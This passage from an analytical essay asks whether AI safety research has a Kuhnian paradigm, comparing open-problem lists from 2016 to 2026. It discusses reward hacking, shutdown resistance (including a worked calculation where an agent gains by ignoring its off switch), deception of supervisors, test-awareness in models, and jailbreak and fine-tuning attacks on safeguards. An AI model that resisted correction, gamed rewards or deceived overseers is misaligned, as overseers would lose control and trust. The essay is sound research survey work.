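His proposal drew several objections. One commenter thought that Shimi was himself trying to give the field a paradigm, though a loose one, and that having a paradigm is a matter of degree. Shimi largely agreed. Another doubted that anybody held the view Shimi was attacking, and Shimi admitted that he had met it only in private conversation. A third compared alignment to engineering, where several approaches to one problem can coexist, just as programmers can write the same procedure with a loop or with recursion.

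If the engineering comparison is right, researchers could keep agreeing on their problems and doing good work without ever adopting a common approach. But the example of loops and recursion favours that conclusion, because programmers know that both can do the same things. Nobody has shown that rival approaches to alignment can all do the same things, and some of them may fail.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks people in the field misunderstand the word "preparadigmatic". He defines a paradigm as an approach to solving problems that has been proven to work. He therefore disagrees with Wentworth, who advised researchers in a field without a paradigm to work hard to explain their concepts, tools and strategy to one another. Kwa doesn't think a paradigm emerges when ideas spread until everyone holds some average of them. He suggests that researchers find out which problems other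 camps consider important, and then use their own methods to solve them. He named five researchers with very different outlooks whose camps researchers might try to impress: Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau.

Kwa's advice fits what happened with the Leyden jar, and it gives the lists a practical use, since solving a problem that appears on lists from different camps might win converts. "Proven" is too strong, though, because Kuhn says that a new paradigm's success is at first mostly a promise, visible in a few incomplete examples. Solving more problems also may not stop the camps from talking past each other. Kuhn argues that two schools will do this to the extent that they disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution, and that each will pass most of the tests it sets for itself. A result can impress all five camps only if they already share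 some idea of what would be impressive.

### Will experiments settle the disagreements?

Researchers in an ordinary science can often choose between two theories by running an experiment for which the theories predict different results. One writer has argued that alignment researchers may not be able to do this. They most want to know how to align systems at least as capable as people across many domains. If they have no such systems to experiment on, and may have to succeed on the first attempt, rival schools could go on for years without a result that counts against any of them. The writer therefore wanted researchers to build agreement deliberately by stating their assumptions and inviting others to challenge them. They would need to agree only on whether a given agenda would help if it succeeded, not on which agenda was best.

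Much depends on whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. If it does, alignment can proceed much like any other science. One reply to the essay called this the central question and added that the evidence should become more informative as AI systems approach human ability, since a sudden break just short of that point would be surprising. The essay and the reply both date from a time when researchers had much weaker models. An AI system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is more like the systems that worried the essay's writer, so the argument for permanent disagreement is now somewhat weaker. The argument is still a serious concern where a model might behave well only because it recognises a test.

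Uncertainty about which questions to ask is also common in established sciences. Adam Shai replied to Shimi (in *All of Adam Shai's Comments + Replies*) that people in experimental neuroscience are not really sure what the right questions are either. Shimi agreed, and added that natural scientists have many ways of gaining knowledge besides making a prediction and testing it. But Shai was talking about which experiment to do next. A neuroscientist can be unsure of that without doubting what a neuron is, whereas some alignment researchers are still asking what an agent is.

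A more basic objection is that Kuhn's theory may be wrong. In another discussion, a sceptic said that the theory is not universally accepted and has no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in Kuhn's book. The sceptic wanted somebody to define "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to test them on data since the 1960s. The sceptic also thought that Kuhn's account suits fields that aim at discovery, where people may disagree about what progress means. AI safety researchers have a practical goal, a superintelligent system that is good for humanity, and on this view they are confused mainly about how to reach it.

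That may overstate their agreement, since the word "alignment" alone covers several distinct aims. The doubt about evidence is harder to answer. Kuhn warned that his schematic account makes a science's path to maturity look more sudden and clear-cut than it has usually been. If the pattern does not hold in general, agreement on problems may still help researchers work together, but it gives no particular reason to expect a paradigm.

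### Progress without consensus

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a science without relying on agreement among its researchers. He and Alan Musgrave edited *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which grew out of a meeting where participants compared Kuhn's views with Karl Popper's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For Lakatos, science normally contains several competing research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they revise when results go against them. A programme is progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be right. It is degenerating if its members revise it only to fit what they already know.

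For example, some safety researchers assume that advanced models will try to deceive the people overseeing them. They would make progress in Lakatos's sense if they predicted a form of deception that nobody had looked for and then found it. If they found nothing and explained each failure by saying the model had hidden its intentions, their programme would be degenerating. Researchers in other camps could judge this record without accepting the assumption.

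The example also shows a weakness in applying the test to AI safety, because a model might really have hidden its intentions. Lakatos also allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so a funder cannot use his account to decide when to stop paying for one. On his account, though, a divided field need not be stuck, because several programmes can all be progressive even if their members disagree about fundamentals and their open-problem lists overlap very little.

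### Signs of a paradigm

Specialist journals, learned societies and university courses are easy to count, but they are not reliable signs that AI safety has a paradigm. Kuhn says that in the natural sciences they have usually appeared when a field first received a paradigm. He excludes medicine, technology and law from this pattern because they exist mainly to meet an outside need, as AI safety does. He adds that such institutions have since acquired a prestige of their own, so a field may set them up without having a paradigm.

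The conduct of research is more informative. A field that shares only an agenda should differ from one with a paradigm in several ways that outsiders can observe:

| What to observe | Shared agenda only | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Why problems leave the lists | Interest moves elsewhere, or people rename them | Rival groups accept a solution, or agree to drop the question |
| How authors word new entries | As broad aims | As narrow questions with an agreed test for an answer |
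| What follows a strong result | Mostly the same school builds on it | People in other schools change what they work on |
| How researchers plan experiments | They disagree about what the outcomes would mean | They agree beforehand on what the main outcomes would mean |
| What people blame for a failed project | The whole approach | The researcher's execution |
| How papers begin | With a defence of definitions and approach | Where the textbook leaves off |

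Changes in what researchers work on are probably the best of these signs, because researchers give something up when they leave a school of thought. Precise wording is a weaker sign because it is easier to produce. A committee can attach a numerical benchmark to every problem on its list, and other groups may still deny that a high score solves anything.

Researchers who share standards should also be able to check one another's claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or the remaining risk. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie classified all of them alone. The measure also misses a good deal, because others have seldom had time to replicate a new result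 before the paper reporting it comes out. Finding out whether rival groups test and use one another's results would require tracing the later work that cites each paper.

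## What the lists of 2016 to 2021 asked for

Two groups wrote most of the early lists, and they disagreed about where to begin. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted experiments on existing machine-learning systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, wanted a mathematical account of ideal agents before anyone built a system smarter than people. The two groups' lists still overlapped in several places.

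### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorts them by where the design goes wrong. The designer of a learning system usually writes an objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour and that it learns to maximise. The formula may be wrong, so that even perfect learning leads to harm. Or the designer may have a reliable way of judging behaviour that is impractical to use often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few examples. Or the objective may be right, but the system acts badly because it learned from too little or poorly chosen data.

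From these three sources they derived five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, because it earns reward for seeing no mess |
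| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone, because it can rarely ask whether anyone is missing something |
| Poor learning from limited data | Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put the wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Poor learning from limited data | Distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training) | Use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory |

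The problems overlap, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged. If people can seldom inspect the robot's work thoroughly, they have to train it on a simpler signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, which makes side effects and reward hacking worse. Asking a person to approve risky exploration fails if the robot has to ask too often, which is the oversight problem again. The paper calls that problem "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the main text. Later authors could easily put the same work under a different heading.

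Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly concerned superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios tended to encourage imprecise speculation and weren't needed to discuss accidents productively. They wrote about practical faults in modern machine learning and proposed experiments that people in the field could start at once. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could have an agent repeatedly move a block through a room full of vases, with the vases rearranged each time, and see whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to. To study oversight, a researcher could hide the reward on all but a random 10% of attempts and see whether the agent still learns nearly as fast.

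The proposed experiments were clearer than some of the concepts behind them. Researchers could run the vase experiment, for example, without agreeing on how to measure side effects. Penalising the distance between the current state of the world and its initial state would discourage side effects, but it would also make the agent resist changes that other people make or that would have happened anyway. Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing works better, but doing nothing can itself be destructive, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box. The measured distance also depends on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan is constant under some descriptions and always changing under others.

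Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 paper with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom into a technical agenda. This is true of reward hacking and side effects, which had received little experimental study, but less true of safe exploration and distributional shift, which machine-learning researchers had already written a good deal about. The paper put both kinds of problem under one heading.

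Amodei and colleagues also named related topics they left out, including privacy, fairness, transparency, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse of AI. They considered these urgent but not part of the problem of accidents.

### Starting from an ideal agent

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which they called an aligned system. Such a system would need to pursue its goals dependably, have the right goals, and cooperate with programmers trying to fix their own mistakes. Most of the questions they thought researchers could already work on concerned dependability.

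One of these questions comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays, even though the copy will make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that accounts for such logical connections. The theory would also have to define what counts as a copy, for example whether the same algorithm in another programming language does.

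Soares and Fallenstein defended this abstract starting point with an analogy to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an idealised machine could play by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idea let programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. They accepted that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but thought this too dangerous for superintelligence.

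They also limited their list to uncrowded problems. For instance, they left out program verification, which they considered crucial to building reliable software, because many people already worked on it. Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration even though they thought it was arguably the most studied of their five problems. Some of the difference between the two lists therefore comes from the rules for choosing entries and does not show that the authors disagreed about what matters.

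Both lists cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues counted this among many cases of reward hacking, and took these cases as a sign of a general problem that researchers should reproduce and study. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing would never be enough, because an intelligent system can exploit features of the world that its designers left out of their tests. They thought designers also needed a formal understanding of why a system would behave well.

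### An agent that resists correction

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or reprogramming it, because either would make it less likely to achieve the goal. This worry appears on both lists, in very different forms.

Soares and Fallenstein devoted a section to corrigible agents, which reason as if they might be flawed and therefore let their programmers correct them. As a toy version they proposed the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the pressing. They thought that simply penalising deception would fail, because the agent would look for behaviour just outside the definition of deception. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, since one that tried and failed could succeed later.

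Amodei and colleagues mentioned shutdown in passing while discussing side effects. They reasoned that a machine should avoid harming the interests of other agents, including people, and that blocking its own off switch can harm those interests. They pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine starts out uncertain about the goal and learns it by working with a person. They called shutdown an interesting problem in its own right but did not include it among their five main problems.

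*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. It described three main approaches to keeping an agent from resisting shutdown. The first makes the agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its reward to compensate. The second makes it behave as if shutdown will never happen. The third makes it uncertain about its goal, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

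Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the agent carries out the plan without asking, the average result is 2. If it lets the person decide whether to use the off switch, and the person always judges correctly, only the good plan goes ahead and the average is 6. But if the person judges wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the average is 6 − 10*e*, which is less than 2 once *e* is above 0.4. The agent would then do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the off switch.

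Everitt and colleagues reported a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Someone who wants the agent to serve people's real interests might accept it, but someone who wants the button always to work would consider the method a failure. By 2018, researchers had a common name and a mathematical model for the problem, but they had not agreed on what a solution should do.

### MIRI's second list

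In 2016 MIRI began a second line of work on the assumption that future general AI might have much in common with the machine learning of the day. Jessica Taylor explained this in a talk published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (MIRI, 2017). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight topics and compared them with the five problems in a paper that Amodei and colleagues had just released.

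MIRI's "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" had counterparts for four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its "impact measures" addressed side effects, and it traced reward hacking to a failure to give systems goals about the world instead of goals about their own sensors. It related "informed oversight" to scalable oversight, and said that "inductive ambiguity identification" posed the same underlying technical challenge as distributional shift. None of its eight topics was about safe exploration. The two lists were not entirely independent, since some of MIRI's topics came out of conversations with Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems".

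Taylor and colleagues explained ambiguity identification with a well-known parable about an army that trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the photographs, all the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and all the American ones are under cloud, so the network learns to detect brightness. A better system would detect that its examples don't settle whether brightness or the type of tank matters, and would ask. One method keeps every hypothesis that fits the past data and answers only when they all agree. Its hypotheses would disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so it would consult a person. At the time, researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the method's guarantees required one of the hypotheses to be correct.

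The two groups set different standards for this shared problem. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well under new conditions and knows when it is performing badly. Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that, after a certain period, a system would make no significant mistakes. They therefore considered a technique insufficient if its set of possible answers contained the right one only about 95% of the time.

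The two groups also differed on oversight. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with the time and money that feedback takes, while Taylor and colleagues were concerned with systems that might deceive a supervisor even when feedback was easy to give. They imagined an AI that writes novels for a person to judge. Even an AI less intelligent than the judge might get away with plagiarism, because copying a book and disguising it is easier than finding the source. They suggested training a system to submit a report with its work, such as a list of the books it had drawn on, but they did not know what form reports should take to reveal kinds of cheating nobody had thought of. This version of the problem is closer to what *Trustworthy Agentic AI* means by scalable oversight ten years later.

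### The comparison of 2018

By 2018 there were enough lists for Everitt and colleagues to compare them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from the AI company DeepMind, had turned four of the five problems of 2016, all but scalable oversight, into small test environments. It also added other problems, such as whether an agent lets people interrupt it. In the first tests, two learning algorithms were good at collecting the reward they could see but failed where it differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle such a difference. The environments gave different groups a common set of tests, although an agent that passes in a tiny grid may still fail elsewhere.

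Everitt and colleagues looked for connections among six published agendas: MIRI's two, the 2016 paper, DeepMind's, one from the University of California, Berkeley, and a broad one associated with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. They added three research groups, including their own at the Australian National University, whose agendas they inferred from recent publications. They reported seven clusters of problems that appeared in more than one agenda:

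| Cluster | Versions in different agendas |
|---|---|
| Value specification | MIRI's problem of the same name; reward gaming and side effects in DeepMind's agenda and the 2016 paper |
| Reliability | MIRI's work on decision theory and logic; self-modification at DeepMind |
| Corrigibility | MIRI's error-tolerant design; safe interruption at DeepMind |
| Security | Isolation from attackers at Berkeley; hostile inputs at Berkeley and DeepMind |
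| Safe learning | Safe exploration and distributional shift at DeepMind and in the 2016 paper; continual learning at Berkeley |
| Intelligibility | Explainable decisions at Berkeley; informed oversight at MIRI |
| Societal consequences | Legal, economic, political and military effects in FLI's agenda |

This is evidence of shared concerns, but weaker evidence than seven clusters might suggest. Everitt and colleagues said that only FLI's agenda was broad enough to cover societal consequences, so that cluster shows that many organisations cared about a subject only one of them had listed. The reliability cluster combines MIRI's whole programme on the foundations of reasoning with a single DeepMind problem, whether an agent might alter itself in harmful ways. Someone who grouped problems only when they meant the same thing would probably count these as two.

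The matches also depend on who makes them, since two careful comparisons of almost the same documents grouped the problems differently. Everitt and colleagues put informed oversight with intelligibility, whereas Taylor and colleagues had compared it with scalable oversight. Everitt and colleagues also put distributional shift under safe learning, although MIRI had treated its closest counterpart, ambiguity identification, as part of specifying values. Both of Everitt and colleagues' choices are reasonable, because explaining a decision helps a supervisor and a system that notices gaps in its data can learn more safely.

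Everitt and colleagues also named five problems that had received less attention. One is that an agent might create other agents that keep running after people shut the original down. Another is that most theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, while a real robot is part of the world it acts on. This second problem and the study of how agents can reason about their own reasoning were central to MIRI's 2014 agenda. This suggests that by 2018 researchers elsewhere had taken up more of MIRI's practical worries than of its theoretical programme.

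### Many people and many systems

The earlier lists mostly concerned a single AI system and the people responsible for it. Everitt and colleagues had listed multi-agent systems among the less studied problems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), made such systems a starting point. Critch had also co-authored MIRI's second list.

Critch and Krueger divided research by whether one person or several relied on one AI system or several. With one person and one system, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants solves the problem, but several such systems with rival owners could still do great damage together. They were most concerned about the risk from what they called prepotent AI, technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was in use.

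Critch and Krueger examined 29 existing areas of research for their possible benefits to human survival, and warned that progress in any of them could also do harm without enough forethought and oversight. Someone could solve all five of the 2016 problems for a single robot without addressing Critch and Krueger's main concern.

### The revised list of 2021

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called their list a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, written with five years of hindsight. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. They named twelve problems in four areas:

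- **Robustness** means withstanding hazards. Systems should cope with rare and extreme events, and with people who deliberately try to fool them.
- **Monitoring** means noticing hazards. It includes detecting unusual inputs or behaviour, making a model's statements honest and its confidence accurate, and finding hidden functions, such as a "backdoor" that an attacker planted during training.
- **Alignment** means giving systems good objectives. Systems should learn human values, act on them and avoid gaming imperfect measures of them. They should also help people work out which values are right, and avoid consequences that nobody intended.
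- **Systemic safety** concerns the setting in which people use AI. It covers machine learning for computer security and tools that help leaders forecast events and make decisions.

Hendrycks and colleagues said in general terms that their sections on robustness and parts of alignment extended the earlier paper, without following each problem individually. A comparison of the two texts gives roughly this result:

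| Problem in 2016 | Place on the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Kept, under the name "proxy gaming" |
| Negative side effects | Kept within a broader problem, "unintended consequences" |
| Distributional shift | Absorbed into rare events, anomaly detection and accurate confidence |
| Scalable oversight | No entry; parts of it appear under proxy gaming and honest outputs |
| Safe exploration | Dropped as a separate problem; advice on cautious behaviour remains under unintended consequences |

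Reward hacking is the clearest case of continuity. Whether scalable oversight also carried over depends on how strictly one reads the entry by Hendrycks and colleagues. They suggested building systems that check claims people could not verify in reasonable time, possibly by having opposing sides argue about them. That is a form of oversight, but they presented it as one way to stop models from gaming human approval.

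The paper focuses on unsolved problems and says that the field has discarded some earlier ones, without specifying which or why. Safe exploration is missing from its list, though the paper presents no solution to it. The authors may have preferred problems that apply more widely, since safe exploration arises mainly for systems that learn by trial and error.

The worry that AI systems would resist correction also received less space. MIRI had given it a section in 2014, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned self-preservation briefly, as one example of an unintended goal that researchers could try to detect. A comparison that records only whether a topic appears would not show this change, because it would count the topic on both lists.

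*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 list as taking a wider view of safety because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. The list is also wider partly because Hendrycks and colleagues included attacks on AI systems and misuse. Amodei and colleagues had known about both but set them aside because they were not accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues left privacy and fairness to related fields.

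Other additions responded to new technology. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, had learned to do arithmetic without being specifically trained to, and that users sometimes discovered a model's abilities only after its release. They therefore wanted ways to search models for dangerous abilities. They also warned that an advanced system might learn to deceive people because deception won it more approval, and might hide this from its monitors. Nobody could have studied unexpected abilities of this kind in the simple agents of 2016, so this entry is not evidence of an oversight in the earlier work.

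Hendrycks and colleagues also rated each problem for importance, neglect and tractability. Adversarial robustness, the study of deliberate attempts to fool a model, was the only problem they placed among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They gave their lowest tractability score to unintended consequences, which now included side effects. The score meant that even a large research effort was unlikely to be very fruitful yet, perhaps because of conceptual obstacles or because the work needed more advanced systems. Five years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had presented side effects as ready for experiments. The 2021 heading also covers harms such as addictive recommendation systems, so the two judgements are not strictly comparable. But a problem that researchers do not expect to solve even with a large effort is not yet a puzzle in Kuhn's sense.

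## What the lists of 2023 to 2026 ask for, and how much they overlap

After 2022, most safety researchers turned to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, and the lists of open problems shifted to these models too. The lists also grew, from five problems in the 2016 list to twelve in the 2021 list. "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models", published in 2024 by Usman Anwar and colleagues, has 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions.

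### Lists for a method, a company and a funder

In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues listed the problems of a single method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Casper and colleagues sorted the problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the model that predicts preferences, or the final model. They also separated problems that researchers could probably fix within the method from fundamental ones that would need a different approach. For example, they classed people's poor judgment of work on very difficult tasks as a fundamental problem. This distinction is useful to anyone looking for puzzles in Kuhn's sense, because it shows which problems they expected to be solvable as stated.

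Anwar and colleagues covered a much wider range of problems. They divided their challenges into gaps in the scientific understanding of language models, weaknesses in the methods for building and deploying them, and problems that arise between the models and society. None of their 18 headings names any of the five problems of 2016, although they discuss several of them in the text.

In early 2025 several organisations published lists, each for its own purpose. Anthropic advised outside researchers on what to study, and its main headings included AI control, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. Google DeepMind described its plan for making very capable AI safe. The plan named four sources of harm (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and the structure of society) and dealt mainly with the first two. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, named 21 research areas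 in which it was ready to spend about $40 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, organised its agenda partly by type of risk, such as cyber misuse, and partly by type of remedy.

Anthropic and Open Philanthropy listed similar problems inherited from 2016 under different names. Anthropic had a heading for scalable oversight and none for reward hacking, while one of Open Philanthropy's areas was "reward hacking of human oversight". That area concerns models that learn to fool the people who grade them, which is close to what Anthropic's researchers meant by an oversight problem.

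### The Singapore list of 2025

The Singapore Conference on AI tried to combine lists like these. A planning committee of eight started from the first International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and 13 other documents. The 13 included the 2021 list and the lists by Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. The committee sent a draft to all attendees and revised it over several rounds.

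The finished document has three areas. Risk assessment covers ways of measuring how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers deciding how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it behaves that way. Control covers monitoring a system once it is running and stepping in when necessary. The three areas are divided into 13 numbered sections, six of which contain several titled entries. The document excludes policy research and concentrates on general-purpose AI, so self-driving cars, for instance, are out of scope.

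The contributors acknowledged that development and control overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can count as part of the system's design or as a control placed around it, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. They defined their terms to avoid confusion, without claiming that their definitions were better than others. They noted that researchers define "alignment" in ways that are not all compatible, and that scientists largely don't know what goals today's systems have, if any. In practice, they wrote, work on alignment is therefore work on behaviour. This approach was probably a sensible way to get more than 100 people to agree on a text, but it also means that they could endorse the list without agreeing on what alignment is.

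Most of the entries ask for better methods without defining success. The entry on attacks, for example, calls for more effective training against them without specifying how effective it must be. A few entries set more precise goals. The goal for mechanistic interpretability is to find and fix flaws better than methods that look only at behaviour. The goal for formal verification is to prove that a system meets its specification, given stated assumptions, though nobody could do this for the most advanced systems.

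### What changed in a year

The Singapore AI Safety Institute published the next edition in July 2026, with contributors from 13 countries instead of 11. It again has 13 numbered sections, but several of the subjects are different:

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Models that recognise when someone is testing them | A remark in the entry on agent foundations | An entry under evaluations |
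| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | Part of the section on robustness | A section |
| AI agents that interact with one another | An entry on testing | A section on design, an entry on testing and proposals for institutions |
| Developers' internal use of their own AI | No entry | An entry |
| Corrigibility and agent foundations | An entry | No entry; resistance to shutdown appears as a risk to measure |
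| Model organisms, which researchers build with a known fault to test safety methods | A section | No entry |
| Editing a model to make one precise change | A section | A mention under interpretability |
| The science of measuring AI risk | A section | No separate section; related problems appear under evaluations |

Most of the additions respond to events. By the 2026 edition, models that recognise tests had become a practical obstacle. When Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The contributors therefore asked for tests that models cannot tell from real use. They also asked how developers can trust their own oversight now that they use AI to supervise AI. They wanted basic measurements that nobody had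 yet made rigorously, such as how research effort is split between people and machines and whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities.

Kuhn thought that a paradigm supplies a field with its puzzles. Here, many of the puzzles came from new products and from people misusing them. This is normal in a field with a practical purpose, and a 2026 list that ignored AI agents would be odd. But it makes the new entries weak evidence that safety researchers are following a programme of their own.

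The removals are harder to interpret. In 2025 the contributors had described model organisms as important and cited a survey that found too little work on them. The 2026 edition dropped the entry without reporting that researchers had solved the problem or lost interest in it. The writers may have needed the space. Some subjects also moved elsewhere. The 2025 edition had an entry on off-switches, and the 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents in which "interruptibility" is one of ten principles. The theoretical question of how to design a capable agent with no incentive to resist correction disappeared. The 2026 contributors wanted researchers to measure resistance to shutdown as an early sign that people might lose control of a system.

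In a few places the two editions record something like progress on a puzzle. The 2025 edition reported that anyone with a model's weights could often undo its protections with a few dozen steps of further training. The 2026 edition reported that the best methods for making a model permanently "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps. It also cited an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data, which made their model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models given protective training afterwards. These figures come from different experiments, so they do not show how much the methods improved in a year, but researchers on this problem do roughly agree on what they are trying to increase, which is the amount of further training a model's protections can withstand.

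Protection against hostile users also improved but remained inadequate. The contributors wrote that developers had made their safeguards much harder to get past. Participants in a public competition still carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in use.

Other entries kept their names but changed in content. In both editions, scalable oversight means finding ways for less capable systems to supervise more capable ones. The 2026 edition adds that nobody can yet verify whether the supervising AI is aligned. It also warns that these techniques are useful for more than safety, because developers could use them to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. A researcher who accepts this might agree that the problem is unsolved but doubt that solving it would make AI safer.

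The 2026 contributors reported a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledged that not all of them agreed on how to rank the research objectives. That is a serious limitation for a funder, who has to choose among the objectives. A long list makes such disagreement easy to accommodate because adding one entry doesn't require anyone to give up another.

### Societal resilience

The most visible change in 2026 was the addition of societal resilience as a fourth area alongside assessment, development and control. Societal resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. In 2025 it had been a single paragraph at the end of the section on control. The contributors explained that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. For example, new AI models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical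 software by more than 1,000%.

Much of the new area is rearranged from earlier material. The first of its three sections, on monitoring the AI ecosystem, has six entries. Five have close counterparts in the 2025 control area: monitoring users, tracking computing hardware, studying how people use AI, identifying AI-generated content, and tracing where a model came from. The sixth, on developers' internal use of AI, is new.

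Of the other two sections, one is about incidents and calls for companies and governments to prepare for attacks at several points. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders to guard against biological weapons. The section also covers defensive uses of AI, shared reporting of incidents, public understanding of AI, and institutions' ability to recover from disruption. The other section is about AI agents that trade, communicate and work online. It calls for ways to identify them, systems that track their reputations, and rules for markets in which they take part. One worry behind these proposals is that people could gradually lose influence as AI systems take over economic and cultural roles, even if no system ever rebels.

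This area also has older precedents, such as "systemic safety", which Hendrycks and colleagues made one of their four areas in 2021. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a section on building societal resilience, and the Singapore contributors linked their fourth area to it. The new heading shows that the subject gained importance, but not that many people independently discovered a new problem.

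The 2026 report, a review of evidence rather than a list of open problems, also shows that a subject can be dropped from a document without being solved. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. A reader who judged experts' concerns by the contents page could wrongly conclude that they had stopped worrying about bias.

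### Open problems in risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) organises its list by the stages of risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. For each stage, the paper describes established practice, explains what the most advanced AI changes, and states the open problems as questions. It also says who should answer each question, such as developers, regulators or independent evaluators.

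The paper classifies problems in a way that bears directly on agreement. Some reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because AI fits badly into established risk management, or because organisations fail to apply what people already agree on. From planning through to changes made to a model itself, there are 34 problems:

| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
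| Lack of consensus | 7 | How can unlearning and similar methods reduce risk durably? |
| Misfit with established risk management | 16 | How can limits on acceptable risk reflect actual harm? |
| Failure to apply what is agreed | 10 | How can organisations be made to consider foreseeable misuse? |
| No type given | 1 | How can anyone foresee harms that emerge only after deployment? |

About a fifth of the problems fall under scientific disagreement in this classification, but the labels are debatable. For example, one problem is how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports into a single estimate of risk. The paper classifies it as a misfit with established practice, but one could just as well call it an unsolved scientific problem.

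Fields with firm standards can put a number on acceptable risk. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely to one in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do instead, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, and take action when a model reaches them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a stand-in for risk, because the harm also depends on who wants to cause it and what defences exist.

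Companies also often ask how much risk a new model adds compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. One may compare it with its own previous model and another with a competitor's, so two companies could both list "measuring risk" as a priority and get incompatible answers about the same model. These comparisons can also let risk build up. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten models is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original level, even though every company passed its own test each time.

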